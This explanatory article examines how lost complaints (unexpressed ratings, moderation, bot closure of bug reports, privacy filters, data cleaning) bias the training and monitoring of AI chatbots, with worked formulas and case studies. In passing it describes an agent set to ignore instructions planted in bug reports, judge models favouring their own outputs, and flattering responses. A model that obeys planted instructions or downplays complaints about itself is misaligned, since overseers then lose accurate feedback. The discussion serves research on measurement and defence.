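# How missing negative feedback distorts the training and monitoring of AI models

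## What is negative feedback, and what does it mean for it to be missing?

Negative feedback is any sign from a user that a response or a product was bad, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint, a bug report, or an angry follow-up message. AI chatbot developers train new versions partly on what users liked and disliked, and use the same reactions to check whether a version already in use works well. Both uses are reliable only if the complaints a developer receives accurately reflect how dissatisfied its users are, and they may not for many reasons.

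Take a simple complaint. A user pastes a month of expenses into a chatbot and asks for the total. The answer is too low, because the chatbot skipped a hotel bill. The user notices, presses the thumbs-down button and types "you left out the hotel" in the comment box. The developer now has more than a click. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years and unlinks it from the user's ID before using it. It may then draw on it for research, for analysis of its services and for training, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

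The complaint can now become a training example, made up of the conversation up to the faulty answer, the answer itself and a label that means "bad". It can also be added to the day's total of thumbs-downs. If enough other people report lost hotel bills, a monitoring chart shows the rise and somebody investigates.

### How judgements train a model

Training examples of this sort are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward, such as points in a game, and the reward is a fixed part of the environment. But nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so RLHF replaces the fixed reward with a learned model of human preferences, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

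The process usually starts with a chatbot that the developer has already trained to follow instructions, using examples of good responses. Paid annotators, who follow written guidelines, and ordinary users then judge its responses. The developer uses these judgements to train a reward model, which takes a conversation and a response and returns a number that should be high when people would approve of the response. Finally, the chatbot responds to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

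A complaint thus affects the finished chatbot indirectly. It slightly shifts the reward model, which then scores many responses that the user never saw. If the reward model's data includes few complaints about skipped items, its scores may not distinguish a complete sum from an incomplete one, and nothing in the last step corrects that.

Judgements come in two formats. A rating concerns one response by itself, on a scale of one to five or with a thumb up or down. A comparison shows a person two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. Almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings on the side, as Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

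P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until this formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so a comparison doesn't show whether either response was good. Lambert's *Preference Data* notes that the preferred answer may only be less incorrect than the other. If the chatbot had offered two totals that both left out the hotel, the user's choice between them would still have been a usable comparison, but it wouldn't have recorded the complaint. A thumbs-down does record that the response was bad, but it doesn't supply a better response to compare it with.

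Developers can still build a reward from single reactions by training a model to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. The reward model estimates the chance that a response will receive a heart, and Meta used that estimate, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a chatbot. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), another Meta team based its main reward on annotators' comparisons. It used predictions of user behaviour, including reactions, only as a supplement because the behavioural data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

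### Explicit and implicit feedback

The user with the hotel bill gave explicit feedback, which is a judgement given on purpose, such as a rating or a written report. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers a judgement, such as copying the answer, asking for a new one, or leaving. Nie and colleagues tried to predict signals of both kinds, including hearts, thumbs, written comments and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. An emoji reaction is explicit by this definition, because the user picks it to express an opinion, but Han and colleagues call it implicit.

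Users give much of their negative feedback in the conversation itself. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts this feedback into four forms that earlier researchers had proposed. Users rephrase the request, say that the answer is wrong, say that it is wrong and how to fix it, or ask for something the answer left out. "You left out the hotel", typed into the chat instead of the comment box, would be an error pointed out with its correction. In the 109 conversations labelled message by message for the paper, negative feedback was frequent in later messages and praise was rare. The paper classes all of this feedback as implicit, which is reasonable because the user is addressing the chatbot and the developer has to infer the complaint from the log. That is not always easy, since a request to label the vertical axis of a chart may be a complaint about the first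 chart or just the next thing the user wanted.

Behaviour without words is even harder to interpret. A user who quits after a response probably disliked it, but one who stays may do so to berate the chatbot. For this reason, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treats such signals as coarse proxies for quality. A user may also leave because the answer was exactly right.

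### What developers use feedback for

Besides training models on feedback, developers use it to choose between versions of a model in A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions and compare the results. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a release and looks at thumbs, choices between side-by-side responses and patterns of use, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Han and colleagues gave three versions of their chatbot at least a million prompts each and compared how often users sent hearts. Some products collect side-by-side choices from users only for evaluation and never train on them. After release, developers monitor feedback for changes over time. These changes can be hard to detect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* concerns complaints that the company could not at first tell apart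 from normal variation in feedback.

Lost complaints harm some of these uses more than others. An A/B test depends on the difference between two versions, so if both lose the same share of their complaints, the worse version still gets more of them. Monitoring can also work if the loss is steady, but a change in what gets lost will look like a change in the model. Training lacks this protection because the reward model learns from the examples that remain, and if all the complaints about one kind of fault are missing, it has no other version to compare with.

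### The chance that a rating arrives

A rating reaches the data only if the user expresses an opinion and nothing removes it afterwards. Call the chance that a user with a given opinion of a response expresses it the speaking probability. Between the user and the data stand filters, where a filter is any rule, person or program that removes feedback before the developer counts it or trains on it. The keeping probability is the chance that feedback, once expressed, survives them. Then

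chance of arriving = speaking probability × keeping probability.

If one in ten users who get a wrong total presses the button, and the filters keep half of those ratings, then ratings arrive from one in twenty of those users. The probability that a user presses the button and the probability that the filters keep the rating can both differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users, so each group needs its own pair of probabilities.

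If the developer records what its own filters remove, it can calculate the keeping probability directly by comparing what went in with what came out. This is harder for a forum that outsiders moderate. The developer can only estimate the speaking probability. It knows what share of conversations drew a rating, usually no more than a few percent, but it doesn't know how many users were dissatisfied and kept quiet.

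A chatbot's average rating measures satisfaction among the people who rate it, but the developer wants to know satisfaction among all users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) formalizes this problem and assumes that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave ratings. If so, the raw ratings make the chatbot look worse than it is, sometimes by a wide margin. Filters that remove mostly complaints have the opposite effect. Complaints can therefore be missing without being under-represented in the data, since that depends on how likely dissatisfied users' feedback is to be recorded compared with satisfied users' feedback.

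### When the missing ratings matter

Statisticians have a vocabulary for this. The statistician Donald Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. His central condition was that the data be "missing at random": given what the analyst did observe, the probability of the observed pattern of gaps must be the same whatever the missing values happen to be. For some kinds of inference he added a further condition, that the observed data be "observed at random". The two together amount to what statisticians now call missing completely at random, a term that the 1976 paper does not contain, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*

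Ratings are missing completely at random if every rating has the same chance of being lost, which is rare in real data. Suppose that every user rated every answer and a storage fault then deleted a random tenth of the ratings. The developer would have less data, but the mix of opinions would be the same apart from chance differences. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries have run out.

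Ratings are called "missing at random", a misleading name, if the chance that a rating is missing depends only on information the developer has recorded. For example, programmers might rate answers more often than people asking for recipes, while within each group satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. A plain average would then give programming too much weight. The developer can correct this by averaging the ratings within each topic and weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. Morandi and Viswanathan state this assumption, call it strong, and relax it in the model they favour.

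Ratings are missing not at random if their absence is related to the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything on record. For example, two people ask the same app to total their expenses on the same day. The one who gets a wrong total presses thumbs-down, and the one who gets the right total closes the window without rating it. Sorting ratings by topic does not correct this distortion, because both requests are about the same topic. Even if every user leaves a rating, a filter that deletes ratings with angry comments can have the same effect. In terms of the two probabilities, ratings are missing not at random whenever the product of the two differs between satisfied and dissatisfied users who look alike in the records.

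Whether data are missing at random depends on the set of variables considered, as Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. Suppose again that everyone rates, and that a filter discards nine in ten ratings from conversations in which the user swore, regardless of the rating. If the developer records which conversations contained swearing, the ratings are missing at random, and the remaining tenth can represent those discarded. If the developer doesn't record this, the ratings are missing not at random, because the users who swore were mostly unhappy. If the filter discards every rating from these conversations, recording the swearing doesn't help, because none are left to represent the missing ones. Mathur and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that complete data have some chance of occurring whatever the values are.

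Recording and using more variables doesn't always help either. The same researchers show that an extra variable can break the condition where it previously held. In their analysis of a Stockholm health survey, wrongly including income pulled the estimated effects towards zero. A developer also can't tell whether the assumption holds by studying the ratings it has, because under mild conditions some missing-at-random process could have produced any given set of observed data. The developer has to justify the assumption from knowledge of how ratings get lost.

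### Unmade, removed and discounted complaints

People say that all sorts of complaints "go missing", so it helps to distinguish the things that could have happened to the one about the hotel.

The user might have seen the mistake, added up the bills by hand and told no one, a loss described by the speaking probability. Or the user might have complained, but a filter discarded the rating, say because the comment contained a card number. The keeping probability describes that loss. A user who never notices the mistake fits neither case, because they have no dissatisfaction to report, and a rating button would not have revealed the fault.

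A complaint might also be recorded but given little weight. In that case nothing is missing in Rubin's sense, and both probabilities could equal one. Nie and colleagues built predictors for thumbs-down and written feedback as well as for more positive signals. To choose which responses to train on, they used only the predictions of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation, because those had been the most reliable. This may well have been a sound decision about how to weight the signals, but collecting more thumbs-downs would not have changed it.

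The right remedy depends on whether users never gave the feedback or a filter removed it. A developer that finds few complaints in its data and concludes that users are reluctant to complain may enlarge the feedback button, while a filter continues to delete most of the feedback users submit through it. The data do not always show why feedback is missing. In the data Han and colleagues used to train their reward model, a response is labeled 1 if the user sent a heart and 0 otherwise, so a thumbs-down gets the same label as silence from a contented or an irritated user.

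## Where do complaints get lost between the user and the training data?

A complaint can be lost at six stages: the user's decision whether to complain, the feedback form, the moderation of public channels, the triage of bug reports, privacy and retention rules, and the cleaning of the training data. Few complaints go through all six. A thumbs-down goes through the form, then the privacy and retention rules, then data cleaning. A forum post or bug report goes to the people who run the product and may never reach a training set. Losses on that route mainly harm monitoring and repair, but they can also affect training if the developer uses public complaints to decide which faults to collect examples of.

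### The decision to speak

People are less willing to put effort into a complaint if they expect nobody to read it. The developer Jamie Teh wrote on social media that stale bots, programs that close reports after a period without activity, made careful reporting on GitHub feel much less worthwhile. Another user replied that they would never report a bug to one such project again. These two remarks don't establish how common the reaction is, but they show how a filter late in the process can make people less likely to report problems in the first place. A developer who examined only the reports its bot had closed would miss the ones that people had stopped writing.

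Complaints may come from very few people. Haque (2026), in *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, collected 600 public reports of problems that affect blind, low-vision or colour-blind programmers. Five people wrote 44% of the 122 reports about GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. For each of the other four tools, the five most active reporters wrote between 7% and 14% of the reports. Copilot may have had a small group of dedicated testers, and a tool without such a group would draw fewer reports and seem more accessible than it is.

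### The feedback form

Some users can't operate the feedback form. Haque's collection includes complaints about chat buttons that appeared only when the mouse pointer passed over a message, which people who control their computer by voice could not find. If a thumbs-down button worked this way, those users could not use it to rate an answer, whatever they thought of it, or to report the problem with the button.

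A form can also accept a complaint without collecting the details needed to act on it. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Among reports with no known AI involvement, 38% lacked adequate steps for reproducing the fault and 43% didn't make clear what the reporter expected to happen. The people who maintain the projects were less likely to confirm such reports. The odds of confirmation were 17% lower without adequate steps and 33% lower if the report didn't identify the affected component. Missing details about the user's system made no measurable difference.

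These are correlations, and vague reports may also be wrong more often. Still, a fault that is hard to describe is more likely to get lost than an equally harmful one that is easy to describe. Asking users for the affected component and the steps to reproduce the fault might save some complaints, but each required field also gives users another reason to abandon the report.

### Moderation of public channels

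Moderators remove spam, abuse and off-topic posts so that users and staff can find the useful ones. This leaves dissatisfied users underrepresented in the feedback if they are more likely than other users to write the kinds of posts that are removed.

In March 2026 the technology site Windows Latest noticed that the official Discord server for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was blocking any message containing "Microslop", an insulting nickname for the company. Blocked messages never appeared in the channel, and only the sender saw a notice that the message contained an inappropriate phrase. After Windows Latest publicized the filter, users evaded it with spellings such as "Microsl0p". Microsoft stopped some accounts from posting, then hid the message history and restricted access to parts of the server.

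Microsoft said that spammers had attacked the server with "harmful content not related to Copilot", at first with walls of text. It said it had added temporary filters for certain terms to slow them down, then locked the server while it prepared stronger safeguards. The company told Futurism that the block on "Microslop" was one of these temporary measures, and according to TechSpot it said that it did not intend to suppress criticism. PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word 'Microslop' in its Copilot Discord server* reports from a visit to the server that people were posting freely again, several of them about slop.

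Windows Latest reports that the filter came before the flood of messages, while Microsoft says it came after. They could both be right if there were two floods. A filter on "Microslop" mostly blocks criticism, because few satisfied customers use the word. If someone wrote that Microslop had broken their spreadsheet, the filter would have blocked the report of the problem along with the insult. The later lockdown was less selective, since closing a channel blocks praise too. No published evidence shows that messages on the server are used to train Copilot, so the missing complaints probably affected Microsoft's understanding of what its users thought.

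Users of Google's forum for AI developers have accused its moderators of deleting or hiding posts about usage limits on paid plans. The accusations are unconfirmed. No moderator has replied publicly in the thread *Moderators why are you deleting posts related to quotas being depleted?*, and the screenshots its participants describe concern the limits, not the deletions. One participant says a moderator emailed to ask when and why they had switched to Claude. If that is true, moderators were at least reading the complaints, and removing a post from public view would not necessarily mean that Google had lost it.

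### Triage of bug reports

Triage means sorting incoming reports by deciding which are genuine, which repeat an earlier one, how urgent they are and who should handle them. Maintainers have good reason to be strict. Liu and colleagues recount that the open-source project curl stopped paying for security reports in January 2026, after a surge of poor submissions pushed the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities below 5%. By April the share was back to about 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the problem as too many good reports.

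AI tools have made reports easier to write, but rejecting all the ones that AI helped with would be a poor way to filter out bad reports. Liu and colleagues compared reports within the same project and quarter and found that maintainers had confirmed those with AI involvement about as often as the rest. The confirmation rate was 11 percentage points lower for reports of bugs that an AI had discovered by itself, mostly because maintainers had not reached a verdict on them.

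Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has one of the most heavily automated issue trackers. According to *Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale* (azkore, 2026), it had received 32,769 reports by March 14, 2026, and about 2,000 more were arriving each week. A user named azkore asked the questions, and Claude gathered the data and wrote the analysis. One Claude model compares each new report with earlier ones and posts a list of possible duplicates. A bot closes the report three days later unless its author objects with a thumbs-down. Another Claude model labels reports, and some labels start a countdown to closure. The time limits in the analysis match those in Anthropic's configuration file, which covers every label below except "duplicate". A separate workflow handles that label.

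| Label | Reason for closing | Days from label or notice to closure | Closed reports with this label, March 14, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| duplicate | resembles another report | 3 | 10,069 |
| autoclose | inactivity | 14 | 5,502 |
| stale | inactivity | 14 | 3,147 |
| invalid | not about Claude Code | 3 | 918 |
| needs-info | lacks version, system or error messages | 7 | 15 |
| needs-repro | lacks steps to reproduce the fault | 7 | 11 |

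Anthropic's script marks a report as stale after 14 days without activity and closes it after about 28 if nobody touches it. The script doesn't mark a report as stale if someone is assigned to it. It also exempts reports with ten or more thumbs-ups, and it doesn't close a report if a person has commented since it was marked stale. According to Anthropic's notes on a change to the script, it had previously closed reports even when users replied to the warning, and the thumbs-up rule had protected only feature requests. Although the timer doesn't take into account what a report describes, reports of faults that affect few people are more likely to be closed because they are unlikely to collect ten thumbs-ups.

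azkore estimates that bots account for 49–71% of closures. The lower figure counts only reports labelled "duplicate" or "stale", which make up 13,216 of 26,792 closures. The upper figure adds those labelled "autoclose" or "invalid" and subtracts about 600 reports that carry more than one label. azkore inferred who closed a report from its label, whereas Haque checked the closing accounts for a sample of 263 accessibility reports on the same tracker. Bots had closed 74% of the sample, or roughly 85% of the reports in it that were closed. Their median closing time was 29.4 days, close to what would be expected from the script for a neglected report. The sample suggests that the figure for the whole tracker is near the upper end of azkore's range, but it doesn't settle the question, because accessibility reports may attract fewer thumbs-ups than most.

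A bug report can be closed without its information being lost. If forty people report the same crash, a bot might close thirty-nine of the reports and link them to the fortieth. The open report still describes the crash, and the closed ones show how many people encountered it, provided that somebody counts them and they really do concern the same crash. When a report of a genuine bug is closed as stale, there is no other open report describing the bug. The text remains on GitHub, but the report leaves the list of open bugs with the reason "not planned", and anyone who tracks the length of that list will see an improvement although nobody has fixed anything.

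Duplicates can also be lost if the report they point to has closed. Another bot locks closed reports after seven days, so no one can add comments. azkore describes a cycle in which a user's report closes, the user files a new one, the duplicate bot matches it to the locked report, and the new one closes too. azkore's example is a fault that made users' names for their saved sessions disappear from a menu. At least 12 reports concerned this fault or related ones. By mid-March, four had closed as duplicates and one as stale, but the fault was still present. Users had traced the cause and proposed fixes, but no known member of Anthropic's staff had commented on any of the 12. An engineer did reply to a related report and promised to raise the matter with the team. azkore could see only public activity, so Anthropic may have been tracking the fault internally.

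Mass closure also happens outside Anthropic. Maintainers and bots closed 5,951 VS Code reports in December 2025 as end-of-year housekeeping, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026). Reports that stay open may also go unread. On the tracker for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Haque found no bot closures and two-thirds of the accessibility reports still open. Maintainers had commented on 2.8% of them, compared with 4.2% for Claude Code.

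### The Next.js backlog

*How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes how the team behind Next.js, a framework for building websites, tried closing inactive reports and then switched to a more careful method. Open reports peaked at 3,109 in January 2025, and the team began closing any that had been inactive for two years, later shortened to 18 months. These limits were much longer than Claude Code's, but the team still closed some reports it should have kept. The date of the last comment doesn't show whether an old report concerns a bug that has since been fixed or one that still exists but nobody has revisited.

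In August 2026, with 2,244 reports open, the team had an AI agent investigate the whole backlog. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, read each discussion, searched for related fixes and, where necessary, tried to reproduce the bug on the reported version and on current ones. It then looked for evidence against its conclusion. It spent half an hour on each report on average, then scored how confidently a maintainer could close it, giving reasons and links to the evidence. Failing to reproduce the bug was not enough alone for a high score.

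The agent could not close or comment on anything, and the team configured it to ignore instructions in the reports, since an attacker might plant them there. Maintainers read the evidence behind every result. By September 4 they had closed 1,462 reports, some outside the review, and 995 remained open. Of the closed reports, 37% concerned bugs that were already fixed, 19% were duplicates and 16% described behaviour that the team had intended. A measure of satisfaction should count the 237 users who reported intended behaviour, because they were unhappy with how the product worked, even though there was good reason to close their reports.

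Anyone who had written or commented on a report could reopen it within 14 days of its closure by giving a reason. Three were reopened, and Hernanz takes the 99.8% that stayed closed as a sign that most of the decisions were right. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mistaken closure lowers it only if somebody notices and objects. A person who filed a bug years ago and has since moved to another framework will not object, and the latest closures were still within their 14 days. Rechecking a random sample of the closed reports would give a better estimate.

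The team has since let agents close up to 25 reports a week without a maintainer. If the first agent gives a report a score of 80 or more, a second agent looks for reasons to keep it open, and both must recommend closing it.

### How accurately language models sort complaints

Language models are good at classifying reports by type. A classifier in *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026) did this at a cost of $0.0003 per report, with a weighted F1 score of 90%. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found. Three reviewers checked 500 of the labels that a model had assigned for Liu and colleagues and agreed with all of them.

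Good classifiers can still lose complaints if the rule for combining them is strict. Haque kept a report only if three models all agreed that it concerned visual accessibility, which left 600 reports and excluded 413 on which the models disagreed. In a manual check of 25 of the disputed reports, 11 were relevant. If that share held for the rest, the rule discarded about 180 genuine complaints. The rule was reasonable for Haque, who wanted a clean sample for studying themes, but a developer that used it to decide which complaints to read would, at that rate, miss nearly a quarter of the relevant ones.

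AI models have had mixed results at detecting duplicate reports. In *PROBE* (2026), an AI judge compared 17,177 pairs of bug findings. It found 98.5% of the real duplicates (recall), and 98.5% of the pairs it declared duplicates were real (precision). In *TianoForge*, Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026) tested ten models on 75 reports from a firmware project, including two confirmed pairs of duplicates. The models typically found one of the two pairs, and most also raised false alarms.

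Deciding whether a complaint is justified is harder. Four of the same 75 reports were invalid, and only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified any of them, about one per run. Its accuracy was 94.7%, the same score a program would get by calling every report valid. The prompt told the models to treat doubtful reports as valid, so they mostly erred by keeping invalid reports rather than discarding valid ones. Four invalid reports are weak evidence of how the models would do on other projects.

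A further problem arises when a model sorts complaints about itself. Anthropic's tracker comes close to this case, since Claude models triage reports about a product built on Claude. There seem to be no direct tests of how models handle such complaints. The nearest evidence comes from models that grade answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), most judge models favoured responses from their own model or family more than humans and unrelated judges did. A model with that bias might be too quick to dismiss complaints about its own answers. It's less clear that the bias would affect a report about session names missing from a menu, which doesn't ask the model to grade an answer. Claude also wrote azkore's critical account of the tracker, although a user had asked for it.

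A model that talks to complaining customers can lose information before anyone sorts the complaints. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer-service agents in simulated conversations based on real complaints. The models often offered compensation before they had found out what had gone wrong, and they did much better when they received the customer's full story at the start. A real customer who accepted an early refund might leave without describing the fault.

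### Privacy and retention rules

Complaints often contain personal data. The user with the missing hotel bill sent in a month of expenses, and someone complaining on Google's forum included a support case number in a public post. Developers delete or redact this material to protect users and comply with the law, and many also delete all feedback after a set date.

A time limit that applies to all feedback, such as Anthropic's five years, removes praise and complaints alike. A rule that discards every conversation containing a card number or a medical detail will remove more feedback about banking and health than about poetry. Weighting the feedback by subject may not correct for this, because filtering by content can remove a larger share of complaints than of praise within the same subject. For example, someone who wants a refund gives an order number, which a satisfied user has no reason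 to include.

If developers remove only the user's identity, they keep the complaint but find it harder to ask the user what went wrong or to notice that ten complaints came from one person. Privacy controls can also restrict which conversations engineers can read, as they did when Anthropic investigated faults in Claude.

### Cleaning the training data

Before training on the remaining feedback, developers remove duplicates, garbled text and examples too vague to learn from, since a model could learn the noise. They seldom publish the details, but researchers who build datasets from complaints describe similar steps. For their simulated conversations, Ng and colleagues reconstructed 14,373 cases from real complaints and checked each for coherence, plausibility, specificity and fit with its category. About 13% failed, and the researchers then chose 2,500 of the rest by hand. Haque dropped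 reports that were not in English or had no text. These steps were sensible for the purpose, but a furious one-line complaint is more likely to fail a test of specificity than a calm paragraph about the same fault.

Cleaning can also carry over losses from earlier stages. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) started from 14,804 Claude Code reports, kept only the 3,536 that were closed and labelled as bugs, and then checked those by hand. It excluded open reports on the grounds that closed ones should contain enough discussion or a confirmation of the fault. On a tracker where bots close many reports, a closed report may contain neither, and the rule also excludes every bug that is still waiting for a fix. A developer that built training examples from its tracker in the same way would leave out its unsolved problems.

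Some data-cleaning rules remove a failure before any user has complained about it. For example, the company behind the code editor Cursor discarded training examples in which its model had made an invalid tool call.

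## How far can lost complaints distort what a developer measures?

A short formula gives the size of the distortion. Suppose that a share p of responses satisfy the user. Let r1 be the chance that a positive opinion reaches the data and r0 the chance that a negative one does. Each is a speaking probability multiplied by a keeping probability. Out of N responses, the developer receives about N·p·r1 positive ratings and N·(1 − p)·r0 negative ones, so

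observed approval = p·r1 / (p·r1 + (1 − p)·r0).

If r1 and r0 are equal, they cancel and observed approval equals p, however few people rate.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses satisfy the user. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users rate, the developer gets 16 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs, and measured approval is 44% instead of the true 80%. If a filter then drops three quarters of the thumbs-downs, five remain and measured approval rises to 16 out of 21, or 76%. This is close to the true figure only because the lost complaints offset the higher rating rate among dissatisfied users. If an engineer later repaired the filter, measured approval would fall back to 44% with no change in the model, and the team might well blame its latest update.

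Lost complaints can also hide real changes in satisfaction. If true satisfaction were 80% and a filter dropped three of every four thumbs-downs but no thumbs-ups, observed approval would be 94%. If true satisfaction then fell to 70%, observed approval would fall only to 90%, which could delay the discovery of faults.

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated this distortion. They took chatbot responses that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10, counted scores of 7 or more as satisfactory, and generated user ratings at rates that varied by topic. About 62% of the responses were satisfactory. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the raw average was wrong by 2.5 percentage points. The error grew to 18 points when dissatisfied users were up to three times as likely to rate, 36 points at up to ten times, and 43 points at up to thirty times. The simulated users rated more often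 than real ones do, but that matters little because the bias depends on the ratio between the two groups' rating rates, not on how high those rates are.

The same researchers cite a real deployment in which raw ratings put quality at 34% and a corrected estimate put it at 83%. By the formula, this gap implies that dissatisfied users' ratings were about 9.5 times as likely to arrive as satisfied users' ratings. The 83% comes from a correction method, though, so it could be wrong too.

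Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the distortion. With a million responses instead of a thousand, the developer in the example would have 16,000 thumbs-ups and 20,000 thumbs-downs. The share of thumbs-ups would still be 44%, but the usual margin of error would shrink to half a percentage point, so the developer would be more confident in the wrong figure. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng examined surveys of support for Donald Trump in which people's willingness to answer was very slightly correlated with their preference. Because of that correlation, answers from about 2.3 million voters would give an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

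### When rankings survive

A biased average can still be useful if the developer only wants to know which of two responses is better. To see when, it helps to replace percentages with odds, meaning the number of satisfied users for each dissatisfied one. At 80% satisfaction the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing the positive ratings by the negative ones gives

observed odds = true odds × (r1 / r0),

and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

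observed log-odds = true log-odds + log(r1 / r0).

In the example, 4 × (2% / 10%) is 0.8, which matches 16 thumbs-ups to 20 thumbs-downs.

Epidemiologists use the same equation. A random sample would contain hardly any people with a rare disease, so they study most of the sick people they can find and only a small share of the healthy ones, a method called case-control sampling. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) shows how to undo the imbalance. The researcher fits a logistic regression, a standard model that predicts log-odds, and subtracts the logarithm of the ratio of the two sampling rates from its constant term. Feedback resembles a case-control sample, but nobody chose or recorded the sampling rates, so the developer doesn't know what to subtract.

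If the ratio r1/r0 is the same for every response, the developer can rank responses without knowing the ratio. Suppose one response satisfies 60% of users and another satisfies 90%, and that for both, dissatisfied users' ratings are five times as likely to arrive as satisfied users' ratings. Observed approval is 23% for the first and 64% for the second. Both figures are far too low, but the better response still ranks higher, and the gap in log-odds is unchanged.

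Lost complaints can reverse the ranking of two responses if the share lost varies with the content of the response. Suppose that every user rates both an answer about a bank charge, which has 60% approval, and a poem, which has 90%. A privacy filter discards nine in ten complaints about the bank answer because they contain account numbers, and it discards nothing else. For every 60 thumbs-ups the bank answer receives, only four of its 40 thumbs-downs remain, so its approval appears to be 94%, higher than the poem's. The poem's true odds of approval are 9 to 1, six times the bank answer's 1.5 to 1, so the ranking reverses whenever the filter keeps fewer than one in six of the complaints about the bank answer.

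Fithian and Hastie note that their equation still holds when the sampling bias depends on each example's features, but the shift then varies by example instead of staying constant. A reward model trained to predict thumbs-ups from the remaining ratings would learn the shifted values and score answers about bank charges too high. The developer can correct this by reweighting the remaining complaints if they know how many the filter removed.

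Even if dissatisfied users are always more likely to rate by the same ratio, average scores can rank two chatbots in the wrong order. Suppose one chatbot satisfies 80% of users on every prompt, while another satisfies 60% on half of its prompts and 99% on the rest, an average of 79.5%. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate, a reward model that predicts observed approval gives the first chatbot 44% on every prompt. It gives the second 23% on half of its prompts and 95% on the rest, an average of 59%. The slightly worse chatbot gets a much higher average score, even though the reward model ranks individual responses correctly. Pooling all the ratings before calculating approval avoids this error, because the second chatbot then gets just under 44%, slightly less than the first.

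A constant ratio can also distort the estimates of a model that is too simple for its data. Fithian and Hastie give a fictitious example in which oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. Their regression allows only one effect of oatmeal for everyone. It estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when fitted to the whole population, but cuts the odds by more than half when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, even after the usual correction. The second estimate is lower because the sampling gives more weight to people without a family history.

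A small regression behind a monitoring chart could go wrong in this way, for instance if users like long answers to some questions and dislike them for others. A large reward model is probably less vulnerable because it can learn separate effects for different kinds of question.

### Choosing between releases

Lost complaints can distort even an A/B test, where the same buttons and filters apply to both versions. If the versions fail in different ways, one can lose a much larger share of its complaints than the other.

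Suppose that 5% of version 1's responses end in a crash and another 5% flatter the user instead of answering honestly. Version 2 crashes on 1% of responses and flatters on 12%. Users complain about every failure, but the developer records all the complaints about crashes and only a tenth of those about flattery, perhaps because a classifier labels the rest as matters of taste.

| Share of responses | Version 1 | Version 2 |
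|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 5% | 1% |
| Flattery | 5% | 12% |
| All failures | 10% | 13% |
| Recorded complaints about crashes | 5% | 1% |
| Recorded complaints about flattery | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| All recorded complaints | 5.5% | 2.2% |

Version 2 fails more often than version 1 but appears to fail less than half as often. The filter removes 45% of the complaints about version 1 and 83% of those about version 2, even though it treats each kind of complaint the same way for both. A less severe filter would also make version 2 appear better, as long as it kept less than 57% of the complaints about flattery.

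The arithmetic would be the same without a filter if only a tenth of flattered users complained, which is plausible because people may enjoy flattery or fail to notice it. The developer might also consider a crash much worse than a flattering answer and prefer version 2 for that reason. But to weigh the two faults against each other, the developer would still need the true rate of each.

### What comparisons lose without "both are bad" votes

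Comparisons between two responses seem less exposed to these errors because people can choose one without deciding whether either is good enough, though sometimes neither is. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, visitors write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models, and vote for one response, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors chose "both are bad" in 17.0% of the votes and a tie in 18.7%.

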